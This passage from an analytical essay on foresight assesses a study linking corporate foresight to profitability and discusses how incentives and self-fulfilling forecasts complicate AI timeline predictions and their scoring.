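### Evidence that corporate foresight pays

An earlier study, *Corporate foresight*, used 107 interviews at 19 multinational companies to examine how foresight might help them innovate. Forty-two of the interviews were with people inside the companies who could describe how they used the results of foresight. Such interviews can show what companies do with foresight, but not whether it makes them more successful.

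Rohrbeck and Kum tried to measure how much companies benefit from foresight. In late 2008 they invited 467 European multinationals to answer a questionnaire, and 83 gave usable answers. Managers rated their firm's foresight practices and the complexity and volatility of its business environment. Rohrbeck and Kum converted these ratings into levels from 1 to 4. They defined a firm's need for foresight as the higher of its complexity and volatility levels. Its foresight maturity was the lowest of its levels for perceiving, prospecting and probing.

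The study classed a firm as "vigilant" if the maturity of its foresight matched its need for foresight, "neurotic" if its maturity exceeded its need, "vulnerable" if its maturity was one level too low and "in danger" if it was lower still. An AI company would probably have a need of 4. If it scored 4 for perceiving and prospecting but 2 for probing, its maturity would be 2 and it would be in danger. Only 2 per cent of the surveyed firms reached a maturity of 4.

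Rohrbeck and Kum then looked at the firms' results in 2015. Vigilant firms made up 63 per cent of those that outperformed their industries on profit and 24 per cent of those that underperformed. Their average profitability was 16 per cent, compared with 12 per cent overall, hence the claim that they were 33 per cent more profitable. Their market value had grown by 75 per cent since 2008, compared with 25 per cent for the average firm, which Rohrbeck and Kum describe as 200 per cent additional growth. At those rates, a vigilant firm worth €100 million in 2008 would have been worth €175 million in 2015, 40 per cent more than the €125 million of an average firm that started at the same value.

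These differences are large, but they come from small groups. Profit figures were available for 70 firms and market values for only 42. The study describes ten vigilant firms that ended as outperformers. If those ten are the 63 per cent, that percentage comes from just 16 firms. Rohrbeck and Kum treated any difference above 15 per cent as significant, but this rule of thumb doesn't show how easily chance could produce the result.

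Rohrbeck and Kum also did not control for research spending, past performance, investment or ownership, and recommended larger samples that would allow these controls. Past performance is especially important because in 2008 the outperforming firms were, on average, less prepared than the underperforming ones. Rohrbeck and Kum take this as a sign that foresight needs time to improve performance, and that well-run firms don't just score better on everything. But it also suggests that many vigilant firms started from a low position, and poor performers often recover somewhat regardless of what they do. This could explain some of the improvement, but not why so many vigilant firms reached the top group.

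Rohrbeck and Kum looked for causes by examining individual firms, but chose only those that fitted the pattern they had predicted. One car maker, for example, had scouting teams in Silicon Valley, Asia and Berlin, and later launched models that appealed to young drivers. Studying a vigilant firm that declined might have shown what else matters. They acknowledge that these cases can't establish cause, but conclude that the study gives "strong evidence" of a positive impact. Rohrbeck went further in a statement published by EDHEC, a French business school, saying that the study "clearly demonstrates that companies benefit a great deal" from preparing systematically. Kum was a manager at Deloitte, where he helped companies set up scenario analysis. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the study, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

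The study is good evidence that large companies had their own foresight practices by 2008, but weak evidence that these caused higher profits. It provides no evidence on whether corporate foresight protects the public, since a company could profit from seeing a dangerous market before its rivals.

### Origins or incentives

For most of the five features, a method designed for companies would solve only part of the problem, which suggests that the methods' public-sector origins are not its main cause.

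| Feature of public foresight | What a method designed for companies would change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The client's decisions are left out | Executives could compare their own options | They may prefer to treat progress as inevitable |
| No probabilities | The company could set a threshold for acting | It may ignore losses to other people |
| Open publication | Plans could stay private | Outsiders could not check the forecasts |
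| A slow cycle | Forecasts could arrive before the decision | Launch dates could still cut reviews short |
| Interested parties are excluded | Staff could contribute what they know | They would still gain from some answers |

The methods' origins in government seem to explain most of the trouble with slow cycles and some of the trouble with the client's own decisions. Incentives explain the rest better. The same kind of conflict arose in the FrontierMath and LM Arena cases, which did not involve foresight methods borrowed from government.

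A company could test whether forecasts depend on who receives them by giving two similar panels the same method and evidence. One would report to the head of product and the other to a safety committee of the board. If the first panel consistently gave later dates for dangerous abilities, changing who receives the forecasts would probably help more than changing the method.

Governments can also change incentives, but requiring companies to practise foresight may not be enough. Rohrbeck and Kum say that German law already requires publicly traded companies to have a strategic foresight system, but that this is difficult to enforce without a clear measure of compliance. A requirement to submit forecasts for outsiders to score later would be easier to check.

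### When a forecast changes the outcome

A forecast can change the outcome it describes, an effect called reflexivity. Public forecasts have this effect too, but it is stronger in a company that can base its budget on a forecast. RAND's researchers argue that optimistic forecasts about AI attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent.

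Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. The American semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for its technology roadmaps, so that firms could plan together. In a chapter for a 1996 book, Gordon Moore wrote that such a trend "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. RAND quotes the remark by way of a 2004 dissertation by Robert Schaller. Moore was a well-placed insider judging in hindsight, and his remark doesn't measure how much of the progress came from the expectation.

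A shared expectation can be useful because if AI companies, safety researchers and regulators all prepare for the same date, the safeguards and rules may be ready together. But a shared expectation also makes forecasts harder to score. If OpenAI has an automated AI researcher by March 2028, nobody will be able to tell how much of the success came from good forecasting and how much from the effort the target inspired.

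A forecast can score badly because the company acted on it. Suppose a company's forecasters say there is a 70 per cent chance that a model will reach a dangerous level by September, and executives stop the training run as a result. The model never reaches that level, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50 per cent, even though it gave the company the warning it needed. The forecasters could instead make the forecast conditional on the run continuing, and leave it unscored if the run stops, but it would then take longer to learn whether their most serious warnings were right.

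Reflexivity also makes it tempting to use forecasts to persuade people. RAND notes that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Such a forecast could help a company raise money, recruit staff or convince a government to act quickly. This creates a motive to exaggerate, but it isn't evidence that any particular leader is insincere. A leader who honestly expected AGI soon would also have reason to say so.

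Spending seems a better test of sincerity, since a company that invests billions loses money if it is wrong. RAND rates capital investment as a highly robust signal of the industry's belief in near-term progress. But if optimistic forecasts attract the investment, an analyst who counts both is partly counting the same belief twice. Checking whether a company uses the same date everywhere would reveal more. If a company tells investors to expect AGI in 2028 but its safety team plans to finish the necessary safeguards in 2030, the company either doesn't believe one of those dates or isn't prepared to act on it.
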